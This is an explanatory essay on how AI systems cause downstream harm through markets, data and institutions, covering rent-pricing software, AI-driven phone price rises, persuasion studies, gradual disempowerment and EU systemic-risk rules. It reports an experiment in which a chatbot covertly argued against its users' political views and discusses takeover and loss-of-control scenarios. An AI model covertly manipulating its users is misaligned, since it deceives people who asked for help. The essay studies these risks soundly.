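# Assessing the wider effects of AI systems on markets, data, institutions and other actors

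## What are the downstream effects of an AI system?

The downstream effects of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the changes that its use causes for people or institutions through at least one intermediate step, such as a change in a market or a shared dataset. Direct harm is harm that a system's output or action does to its user or immediate target. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine does direct harm. If people use chatbots to file many more lawsuits, and this delays everyone else's cases, the delay is a downstream effect. Downstream effects can be good or bad and can reach people who have never heard of the system. Safety assessment is the work of finding out what harm a system may do and deciding whether to release, change or restrict it. Downstream effects pose a problem for this work because it usually starts from the system and its outputs.

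### From one recommended rent to a city's rents

Software that recommends rents to landlords is a useful example because it works in few steps, and a court case has made many of them public. RealPage is the largest US supplier of such software for apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed in the antitrust case it brought against the company in 2024, describes how RealPage's newest product works. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit at a given property, and two more predict how likely a current tenant is to renew. The software combines these predictions with data about the property to calculate a recommended rent. According to the department, the data included information that competitors normally keep from each other: applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from many rival landlords.

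Suppose the software recommends $2,020 a month for an apartment that the manager would have listed at $2,000. That number is the system's output, but no tenant has paid it yet, and the landlord can refuse it. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) relates the government's account that refusing took time and trouble, and that RealPage encouraged landlords to switch on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. The more landlords did so, the less human judgement affected whether a recommendation became the rent.

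Next the tenant signs the lease or looks elsewhere, and the number of landlords using the tool starts to matter. If only one does, the tenant may find something cheaper across the street, and the landlord has to lower the rent. If most do, the rent across the street comes from the same models. Landlords without the software notice that the going rate has gone up, and they can charge more too. The new lease at $2,020 also joins the data behind the next round of recommendations.

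RealPage is the developer here because it builds and supplies the system. The landlords and management companies that use it are the deployers, though they also supply its data, so the roles overlap somewhat. A tenant who pays too much because the landlord accepted a faulty recommendation is the system's immediate target and suffers direct harm. A tenant in a building that never licensed the software, whose rent rises because rents in the neighbourhood rose, feels a downstream effect. For both tenants, the extra rent is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it, because neither took part in the sale of the software licence.

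Tenants whom rent-pricing software affects only indirectly are easily overlooked. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that a federal court had approved settlements between renters and the companies they had sued. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, defines the class as people who paid rent directly to the owner or manager of a property with a RealPage licence at some time between October 2018 and November 2025. This excludes renters in other buildings, regardless of how their rents changed.

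None of this proves that the software raised rents. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and they settled before the court decided the case. RealPage's separate deal with the federal government includes no damages or admission of wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In the District of Columbia's own case, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Court papers show how the software could raise rents, but measuring the size of any effect requires studies of actual rents.

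Any such study needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the system. Rents also rise when wages rise or when builders build too little, so a rise after landlords adopt the software is weak evidence by itself that the software caused it. "Without the system" could mean managers with spreadsheets, a rival's software, or the same software without competitors' data. The federal settlement implies the last comparison, because it lets RealPage go on selling its products but bars it, with narrow exceptions, from using rival landlords' nonpublic data to calculate a recommendation. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Someone who wants to know whether automated pricing itself is good for tenants would have to choose a different counterfactual, and might get a different answer about the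 same city.

### Why sound outputs can add up to harm

A tester could check every recommendation that rent-setting software makes to see whether it predicts applications and renewals accurately, treats similar apartments alike, and avoids absurd rents. The software could pass all of these tests while rents rose across the city. It might even score better as they rose, because a higher rent is the accurate recommendation once every competitor charges more.

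Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Say that each landlord raises rents by 50 cents for every dollar by which the city's average rent rises, and that the tool adds another $20 a month wherever landlords use it. If one small landlord adopts it, that landlord's tenants pay $20 more and the city's average hardly moves. Now let landlords with 60 percent of the apartments adopt it. The first increases lift the average, which prompts further increases, until the process settles. The final rise in the average is the share of adopters times $20, divided by one minus 0.5:

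0.6 × $20 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $24

Tenants in buildings that use the tool pay $32 more a month, of which $20 is added by the tool and $12 comes from the rise in average rent. Tenants in all other buildings pay $12 more. In a city of 100,000 rented apartments, the total is $2.4 million a month, although no single recommendation is off by more than about one or two percent.

Part of this is small harms adding up. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and become visible only across a whole system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls this pattern "accumulation" and lists it among the ways risks spread from AI systems into society. A patient tester with enough data could still detect such a harm, because the $20 is there in each building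 from the start.

The $12 is harder to detect because it appears only after many landlords have adopted the tool. Testing one copy in one building will not reveal it, however large the sample. It depends on the tool's market share and on how landlords respond to one another, neither of which is a property of the software. A developer could estimate both before launch, but only by studying the housing market.

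Effects can also build up over one person's use of a system. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of psychological harm that some users suffer from over-reliance on chatbots. The harm comes from the pattern of many conversations, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

People in AI policy at first mostly sorted the technology's risks into two categories, accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a system for an unethical purpose, such as faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these categories leave out a great deal because they cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural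 perspective by considering how a technology changes people's environment and incentives.

The railway network of 1914 may have made war more likely even though it worked as its builders intended and nobody misused it. On one interpretation of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

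Structural conditions, such as competition, also shape how a technology is designed and used. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off, so a better vision system would not have helped. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

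Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the perspectives by what would have to change for the risk to fall. People who think in terms of misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents want a more careful engineer. From the structural perspective, changing any one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow off.

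The rent case meets this test only in part. The harm is structural in that the city's rents would barely move if one landlord gave up the software, and it can occur without a malfunction or bad intent. But the Justice Department alleges that RealPage and its customers knew the software would align competitors' prices, and if that is right, the case also involves misuse. RealPage could also make a difference on its own, because a redesign of its product reaches all of its customers, and the federal settlement depends on this. The structural perspective fits a crowd of small actors best and can understate a dominant supplier's responsibility. Most real cases mix bad intent, carelessness and incentives, so it is safer to ask about all three than to assign a case to one of them.

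Later papers define the category more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "structural risks" only for harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. A deliberate scheme to align rents would not count under that definition. The paper also excludes structural risks from its scope because it considers a single technical solution to them unlikely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also omits them from its list of risks, though it does not object to auditing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps a division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (a term that EU law defines more narrowly). Its systemic risks are effects on labour markets and on human autonomy, and a citywide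 rise in rents does not clearly fit either.

### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, proposed three levels of evaluation to show evaluators where to look for risks, which sorting risks by cause does not do. Each level takes in more of the setting than the one before. At the capability level, evaluators examine the system itself, including its training data, model and outputs. At the human interaction level, they study what happens when people use the system for their own purposes. At the systemic impact level, they study the society, economy or natural environment around the system.

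The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess a plant's safety by examining how each component could fail and adding up the results. This worked for hazardous materials in controlled processes, but it works badly where people and software interact with a lot of freedom, because the combination can do harm even when every component does its job.

For the rent software, a capability evaluation would measure how well the models predict applications and renewals. An evaluation of human interaction would record how often managers override a recommendation, how long overriding takes, and whether they stop trying after a few months. At the systemic level, economists would compare rents across a metropolitan area with an estimate of what they would have been without the software. All three evaluations can run at the same time, and a finding at one level is often a reason to look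 at another. For example, if managers almost never override the software, economists have reason to expect rents to follow its recommendations closely.

Evaluators have worked mostly at the first level. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most dealt with capability, and few with human interaction or systemic impact. The count is three years old, but the reasons for this imbalance remain. Systemic effects are noisy and particular to a place, and evaluators often cannot observe them until the system is in use. Before then, they have to rely on forecasts or experience with comparable technologies.

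Other papers divide effects into similar levels but define them differently. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects (immediate outputs), second-order effects (longer-term results of deployment) and third-order effects (broader changes that follow from AI's role in society). *CIRCLE*, published a year later and sharing several authors, gives productivity, profitability and return on investment as its examples of tertiary effects, all of which are effects on the organisation that deploys the system. That list would include a landlord's extra revenue but not the tenants' loss. The meaning of "externality" also varies. Weidinger and colleagues apply it to unintended effects on people who use a system or see its outputs, whereas economists use it for costs to people outside a transaction.

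### The ecosystem, and its external costs

An AI system's ecosystem is the network of developers, deployers, users, data sources, institutions and other AI systems that affect one another. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps the datasets, models and applications at the technical core of this network and links each one to those it depends on. In March 2023 the map held 262 items from 63 organisations, with 356 links between the items. In one chain, a group called LAION made a dataset from photographs that people had posted online, researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on a filtered version of it, and the company Stability AI built an editing tool for the public on top of Stable Diffusion. A flaw in the dataset can affect people who use the tool, even if they do not know the dataset exists.

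Downstream effects can also reach people and companies that have no technical connection to the system. RealPage's recommendations, for example, may reach landlords who do not use its products, and those landlords' tenants, through the market. The ecosystem also includes rival software companies. The Justice Department alleges that RealPage's store of landlords' data kept them from competing unless they made similar deals for data of their own.

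This section discusses energy and water use only as examples of external costs. A data centre may draw its cooling water from a source shared with neighbours who are not party to the contract between the AI company and its customers. Evaluators can measure a model's electricity use at the level of capability, but the local effects of that use depend on the area's grid, water supply and ecology. The effects of the rent software are harder to assess than those of the data centre because evaluators cannot directly measure the rent that a tenant would have paid without it.

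## Which effects should a safety assessment count?

Any widely used AI system changes far more than a safety team could study, so assessors need a way to decide which changes to count. They can ask how severe an effect is, how many people it reaches, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone could have foreseen it. They can also ask how much the system adds to what would have happened anyway, and whether the effect wrongs people or merely leaves them worse off. A leak of poison into a city's water would count under all six tests. The tests conflict for many downstream effects, as two cases from late 2026 illustrate.

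### Dearer phones

AI data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones and laptops. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. It expects the average price of a smartphone to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. It also expects makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025, and regards demand from AI data centres as the main cause. The higher prices would also affect phone buyers who have never used a chatbot.

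How severe is this? IDC's percentages imply that the average phone cost about $455 in 2025, so the average will have risen by half in two years. But the average also rises when cheap phones disappear from the shops, even if no phone's price changes, as GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, which was 42 percent of the total, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, or 19 percent. Suppose that these phones cost $130 on average and all the others $690, which gives the 2025 average of $455. If both prices stayed the same and only the mix changed, the average in 2027 would be:

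0.19 × $130 + 0.81 × $690 ≈ $584

On these assumptions, more than half of the forecast rise comes from the loss of cheap phones. IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 percent, which is unwelcome for someone buying a $690 phone. But a person with $130 to spend may find nothing to buy, which is a serious loss if the phone would have been the household's only computer. An assessor who looked only at the average, or only at the number of buyers, would miss who bears most of the harm.

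The effect is reversible in the sense that prices can come down again. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, though other industry reports suggest the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030. But lower prices later would not make up for what a student missed by going without a phone for two years.

Lawyers and philosophers also treat foreseeability as a condition of blame, and the effect on phone buyers is only partly foreseeable. It is easy to predict that a huge new buyer of memory will raise its price, but hard to predict by how much, even for specialists with current sales data. In August 2026, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by a record 16.7 percent that year (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December it had revised the drop to 14 percent and cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. A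 developer estimating this effect before training a model would have had much less information.

### When a higher price is a harm

The rise in phone prices is a pecuniary externality, an effect on outsiders that works only through prices. Economists usually separate such effects from other externalities, such as pollution. If a phone costs $20 more because its memory costs $20 more, the extra $20 passes from the buyer to the memory maker. When a factory fills a neighbour's house with smoke, no one gains what the neighbour loses. Higher memory prices can also be useful, because they direct chips to the buyers who will pay most and give makers a reason to build more capacity.

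Nearly every purchase makes something slightly more expensive for someone else, and nearly every good new product takes customers from an older one. If a safety assessment counted these effects as harm, the most successful systems would in practice rank as the most dangerous, simply because people bought them.

Those are good reasons to leave out ordinary price changes, but they do not cover every case. The buyer willing to pay the most is often simply the richest. A data centre operator can outbid a family for memory no matter how much the family needs a phone. The resulting transfer from the family to the chipmaker's shareholders cancels out in dollars, but the family's loss may matter much more than the shareholders' gain. The economists' argument also assumes that markets are competitive and that people can borrow or insure against bad luck. Where a few sellers can hold back supply, or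 where people have no such protection, a price rise can leave society as a whole worse off.

A price can also rise because somebody did something wrong. A tenant whose building doesn't use rent-setting software, but whose rent rose with others in the neighbourhood, loses only through prices, as the phone buyer does. But if the Justice Department's allegations about RealPage are right, the rise began with competitors improperly sharing data. Tenants have a fair claim to rents set in competition, whereas nobody has a claim to the memory prices of 2025.

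So a safety assessment should not exclude an effect just because it is "pecuniary". It can reasonably ignore most price effects but count those that put a necessity out of poor people's reach or result from wrongdoing. Even then, the developer's safety team may be the wrong people to act. A government can subsidise cheap phones or investigate memory makers, and neither remedy requires changing a model.

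### What one system adds

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a system minus the expected harm without it. Measuring risk this way avoids blaming developers for harm that would have happened anyway. For example, a chatbot adds little risk if it repeats dangerous instructions that anyone can find with a search engine in a minute.

The result depends heavily on the counterfactual. Suppose ten AI companies compete for memory and one cancels its order. If the other nine would buy the chips at almost the same price, the cancellation saves phone buyers almost nothing, and the company can truthfully report that its marginal contribution to phone prices is close to zero. Each of the other nine can report the same, so the ten contributions add up to almost nothing, even though the companies' orders together take half of the world's memory capacity.

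Something similar can happen over time when developers compare each new model with the models already on the market. Suppose every release raises some risk by 2 percent over the one before. Each increase looks small, but after 35 releases the risk has doubled.

One remedy is for an assessor to compare the world as it is with a world that lacks only this system, and then with a world that lacks every system of its kind. The first comparison helps a company decide whether cancelling its own release would do any good. The second matters more to a regulator, who can set a rule for all ten companies at once.

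### A small shift in many minds

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

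A 1-point shift in one person's leanings is trivial, but a popular chatbot has many users. Suppose half of an electorate of 100 million uses a chatbot that covertly favours one side, and half of those users start out on the other side. If the chatbot converts 1 percent of those 25 million people, 250,000 voters switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so together they would overturn a lead of just under 500,000 votes, or half a percentage point. The downstream effect is that voters who have never used the chatbot live under a government they would not otherwise have had.

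This calculation is only as reliable as the 1-point estimate it uses. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, before any adjustment for participants' initial views. The measured effect is smaller than that. The true effect could be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, and multiplying by 25 million also multiplies the error. Assessors who want to count small effects on large populations need very large studies, because otherwise the total will be mostly noise.

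The open conversation has the opposite problem, because it works well but only on people who agree to have it. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Their advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster, and trained experts matched an AI limited to human speed and length. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbots got a reply from only 1.7 percent of the voters they texted. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as persuasive as the one in the experiment, the average shift across all the voters texted would have been about 0.36 points, less than the covert chatbot's 1 point.

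Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion has had little effect outside studies, noting that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the midterms' AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI's advantage over professionals in the lab probably does not carry over to the real world, but warns that persuasive ability is much harder to measure than skill at mathematics. The election evidence is rather imprecise, because the polls missed by about four points in key races, and an error that large could easily hide a half-point shift in either direction.

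*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments on British political issues in which between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later. Most of the change in opinion had faded by then, but the result of an election held in the first week would still stand. An assessor should therefore ask whether the decisions people make under an influence can be reversed, as well as whether the influence itself can.

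The size of the shift has little to do with whether anyone is wronged. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, an open conversation that moves people 21 points may wrong nobody if its reasons are honest. A commercial chatbot that secretly argued a political case would wrong its users even if it moved none of them, because they asked for help and received hidden advocacy. Phone buyers, by contrast, suffer a real loss without being wronged.

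A safety assessment should count some losses even when nobody has been wronged. People can suffer badly from changes that nobody had a duty to prevent, and governments routinely respond to such losses with unemployment benefits or disaster relief. The assessment should include any wrong, however small its measured effect, and judge other losses by their severity and reach.

### How wide should the scope be?

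Assessing even these fairly simple cases requires election arithmetic and a view of the memory market. This difficulty helps explain why many people who work on safety prefer a narrow scope that covers direct harm and catastrophe and leaves the rest to others.

Part of their case is that some effects are easier to measure than others. Evaluators can test in a few weeks whether a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon, but they can't learn what it does to phone prices by testing the model. However, how hard a harm is to measure has no bearing on how large it is, and some downstream effects are easy to track. IDC, for example, already counts phones for its own purposes.

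A better argument for leaving out wider effects concerns accountability. A developer can retrain or withdraw its model, but it does not control the electorate. If it has to report on forty social trends, its managers may pay less attention to the two or three dangers they could address, and readers can miss an alarming test result in a long report. Still, an assessment can count an effect without blaming the developer for it, and developers can influence some downstream effects that they do not control. RealPage, for example, encouraged landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. An AI company likewise decides whether its customers can instruct a chatbot to argue for a cause in secret.

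The third argument is that catastrophes should come first because there may be no second chance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that it may be too late to resist once it is obvious that AI systems are taking over, or that a small group is using them to stage a coup. It also argues that work on slower harms is less urgent now because people will have time to understand them and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI.

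Supporters of a wide scope answer that with some slow harms, there is never an obvious moment to respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which less severe disruptions accumulate and weaken society's resilience, without a single agent or defining event. Much of the work of managing such a risk would have to happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly converge until society collapses. In such a case, assessors working with a narrow scope would check each model for a catastrophic capability, find none, and approve every release.

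Which effects to count depends partly on the assessment's purpose. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a short list of effects that could change that decision. A government or an independent institute reviewing the whole industry once a year can consider prices, elections and jobs. This division of labour fails if nobody carries out the yearly review or if companies refuse to supply the data for it.

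### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for a wide scope. It argues from six claims that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if there is no sudden takeover and no AI system deliberately seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with human interests, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. They cite seized property and genocide as evidence that such systems can go terribly wrong, sometimes within a few years.

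Kulveit and colleagues next ask what keeps these systems aligned at all. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. People also have influence because the systems cannot run without them. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and for more than a century about 60 percent of US national output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep the population healthy and cooperative. The paper cites rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. These states are the closest thing to direct evidence in the argument, and they support a tendency more than a law. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, so good institutions can survive when a state needs its taxpayers less, at least if the institutions were already in place.

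The third claim is that both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, as the calculator took over arithmetic, but people still decided when and why to do them. AI could make those decisions too. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that let AI decide, and young people would have less reason to train for work that machines would soon do.

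*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may vanish but denies that people would lose economic power, because they would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would flow to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument can reply that ownership protects people only as far as the state is willing to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no other income. Capital would also be concentrated in few hands on the paper's own account, so most people would be in a weak position even if its more hopeful view is right.

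The fourth claim is that AI systems will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively. Media companies, for instance, already tune their products to hold people's attention, and AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster. The critique answers that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, so others will imitate those who are flourishing. This is plausible for an obvious addiction but less plausible for a change in values because, as Kulveit and colleagues observe, culture shapes what people want, including their idea of a flourishing life.

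The fifth claim is that failures spread from one system to another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence legislation and public attitudes. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, citizens come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stops needing their taxes.

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and a realistic forecast would include that conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken as automated surveillance and policing make protest less effective. Neither side has a close precedent, because the many successful cases of resistance to governments and employers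 all occurred in societies that still needed people to work and to staff the police.

The final claim is that these changes could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider this effectively irreversible. They distinguish it from a milder outcome in which people stay rich but have less and less say over a growing economy.

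The critique is strongest on this point. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems are truthful and do as they are told, those people will learn that they are about to lose power, and they have strong reasons to cooperate to keep it. According to the critique, the process is therefore likely to end with a small elite in charge, unless the AI systems are misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Its guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

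One answer is that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the example also supports the critics, because English kings lost their powers through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

The sixth claim is speculative and is given no probability in the argument. The earlier claims are less speculative, and even according to the critique, competition could strip most people of influence without a coup. This possibility matters more to the scope of an assessment than whether an elite survives at the end, because a lasting loss of influence by most of humanity would easily pass the tests of severity, numbers and irreversibility. It would fail the test of marginal contribution for every individual model, which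 is a good reason not to use that test alone.

Even gradual disempowerment may not leave much time to respond. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that the process is slow only compared with a sudden takeover and might last just a few years. A legislature can take that long to agree on what to measure.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the share of popular culture still created by people. These figures cannot come from testing a single model, but a statistical agency could collect them. Developers could help by reporting, for example, how much money their systems spend without human approval.

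The phone market offers a small test of this approach, because Kulveit and colleagues describe AI outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials as one route to disempowerment. On present evidence, the memory shortage is a poor match for that route. The companies buying the chips are owned by people and sell services to people, and chipmakers can respond to high prices by adding capacity, although IDC expects AI and servers to get the new capacity first. Two or three years of high phone prices would be weak evidence of anything more than a shortage. A decade-long fall in the share of chips, electricity and land available for people's own use would be stronger evidence, but an assessor who dismissed each year's prices as a mere pecuniary externality would miss it.

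### Benefits, and who decides what counts as harm

Almost any useful technology would fail an assessment that counted only harms. The memory in data centres runs services that people value, and persuasive AI can serve good causes. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised nearly three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But benefits and harms often fall on different people, so subtracting one from the other is not enough. Under conventional cost-benefit analysis, a change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do, so it can pass even if a family that cannot afford a phone receives nothing. Assessors should therefore show who gains and who loses before they report a net figure, and should say whether anyone plans to pay the losers.

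Assessors should use the same counterfactual for benefits and harms. A developer may argue that its model adds little risk because a rival's model could do the same damage. If so, the rival's model could probably have delivered most of the same benefits. A company that claims credit for all of its model's benefits but takes responsibility only for the additional harm is using a different baseline for each.

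People can agree on how many decisions AI makes and still disagree about whether to count the transfer of those decisions as a harm or a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues generally treat it as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people are often selfish and incompetent, that well-aligned AI might govern better, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

Someone has to choose which effects to count. Developers know the most about their systems but have an interest in the answer. Regulators have more legitimacy but tend to see the harms that their own laws already name. The people affected know things that neither group does, such as what it means to lose a $130 phone. But when the effects are downstream, these people may be hard to find, and many will not know that an AI system contributed to their loss. Jedlička's emphasis on interpretation also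 applies here. He expects people to respond to AI according to what they believe it is doing to them, and rival groups already describe the same technology in incompatible ways.

Asking people afterwards has a further drawback when the effect is a change in what they think. If a chatbot shifts its users' politics, many of them will be content with the shift. In its most sympathetic version of the disempowerment scenario, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people who have come to believe that AI systems deserve a growing share of the world's resources, and who choose AI advisers that play down what people would give up. A survey of these people might find hardly any complaints. One partial safeguard is to ask people before a system spreads which changes they would regard as harmful, publish the answers, and judge the later results against them. People are entitled to change their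 minds, and sometimes they will be right to, but a published record would at least make the change visible and open to argument.

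## Which effects do current laws and company frameworks cover?

Lawmakers and AI companies differ on which effects developers should look for. European Union law covers the widest range, including effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. California and New York have passed laws about disasters. The leading companies' own safety frameworks are closer to the American laws, but they differ from one another in how they treat persuasion. All of these laws and frameworks concern what a company must assess and report, while liability law largely determines who pays for harm afterwards.

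### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. These developers must assess and reduce their models' "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models because of their capabilities or impact.

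The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary usage. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model through the products built on it to their users.

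The condition about capabilities excludes the most effects. Software that only recommends rents is not a general-purpose model, so these rules do not apply to it, however much rents rise. A chatbot with 100 million users may change how a whole country writes or votes, but if a much older model could have had the same effect, the chatbot's developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

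*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned this definition into a working procedure. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories as of February 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date for full enforcement.

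Signatories of the Code must always assess four risks. The first three are that a model helps someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, large-scale cyberattacks, and that people lose the ability to direct or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or important decision-makers. The chatbot that covertly argued against its users' politics would fit this description well if a company deployed it widely. The Code lists persuasion alongside deception as a means of distortion, so even an openly persuasive campaign could qualify.

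Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. They list possible risks, using examples that include economic security, democratic processes, public mental health, discrimination, the environment and concentration of power, then analyse whether each one meets the legal definition. If it does, they must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and they may not go ahead with the model unless they judge the risk acceptable. They have to set measurable tiers based on what the model can do for the four compulsory risks, but may use different criteria for other risks where such tiers are unsuitable. This is sensible because a capability test cannot measure unemployment.

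The important decision is therefore whether to drop a risk before estimating its size. For example, a developer must consider whether its new model could threaten economic security by putting a country's translators and clerks out of work within a year. But it can drop that risk without estimating it if it concludes that existing models would displace the same workers anyway. Its competitors could all honestly do the same, as with their orders for memory chips.

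The Code also lists characteristics that weigh in favour of treating a risk as systemic. They include wide reach, chain reactions and harm that is hard to reverse, which fit downstream effects. They also include harm that outpaces any response and harm that a small number of actors can set off, which fit sudden disasters. A slow change caused by millions of ordinary users has neither of these last two characteristics, but the Code does not require them.

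Some research methods in the Code would help in studying slow changes. The Code suggests market analyses, surveys and community consultations, and requires developers to monitor their models after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, showed signatories how data on real use can contribute to risk assessments. Such data can show what people ask a model to do, but they reveal much less about people who never use it, such as the translator who lost a client.

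### What moved between the drafts

Independent experts wrote the Code over about nine months, during which the list of compulsory risks shrank from six, in the first draft of November 2024, to four. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the original six, which included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research as well as early versions of the final four. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU’s draft AI code*, the entry on persuasion and manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The quoted phrase was an unusually clear reference to a downstream effect, because knowledge can become more uniform without anyone trying to manipulate people.

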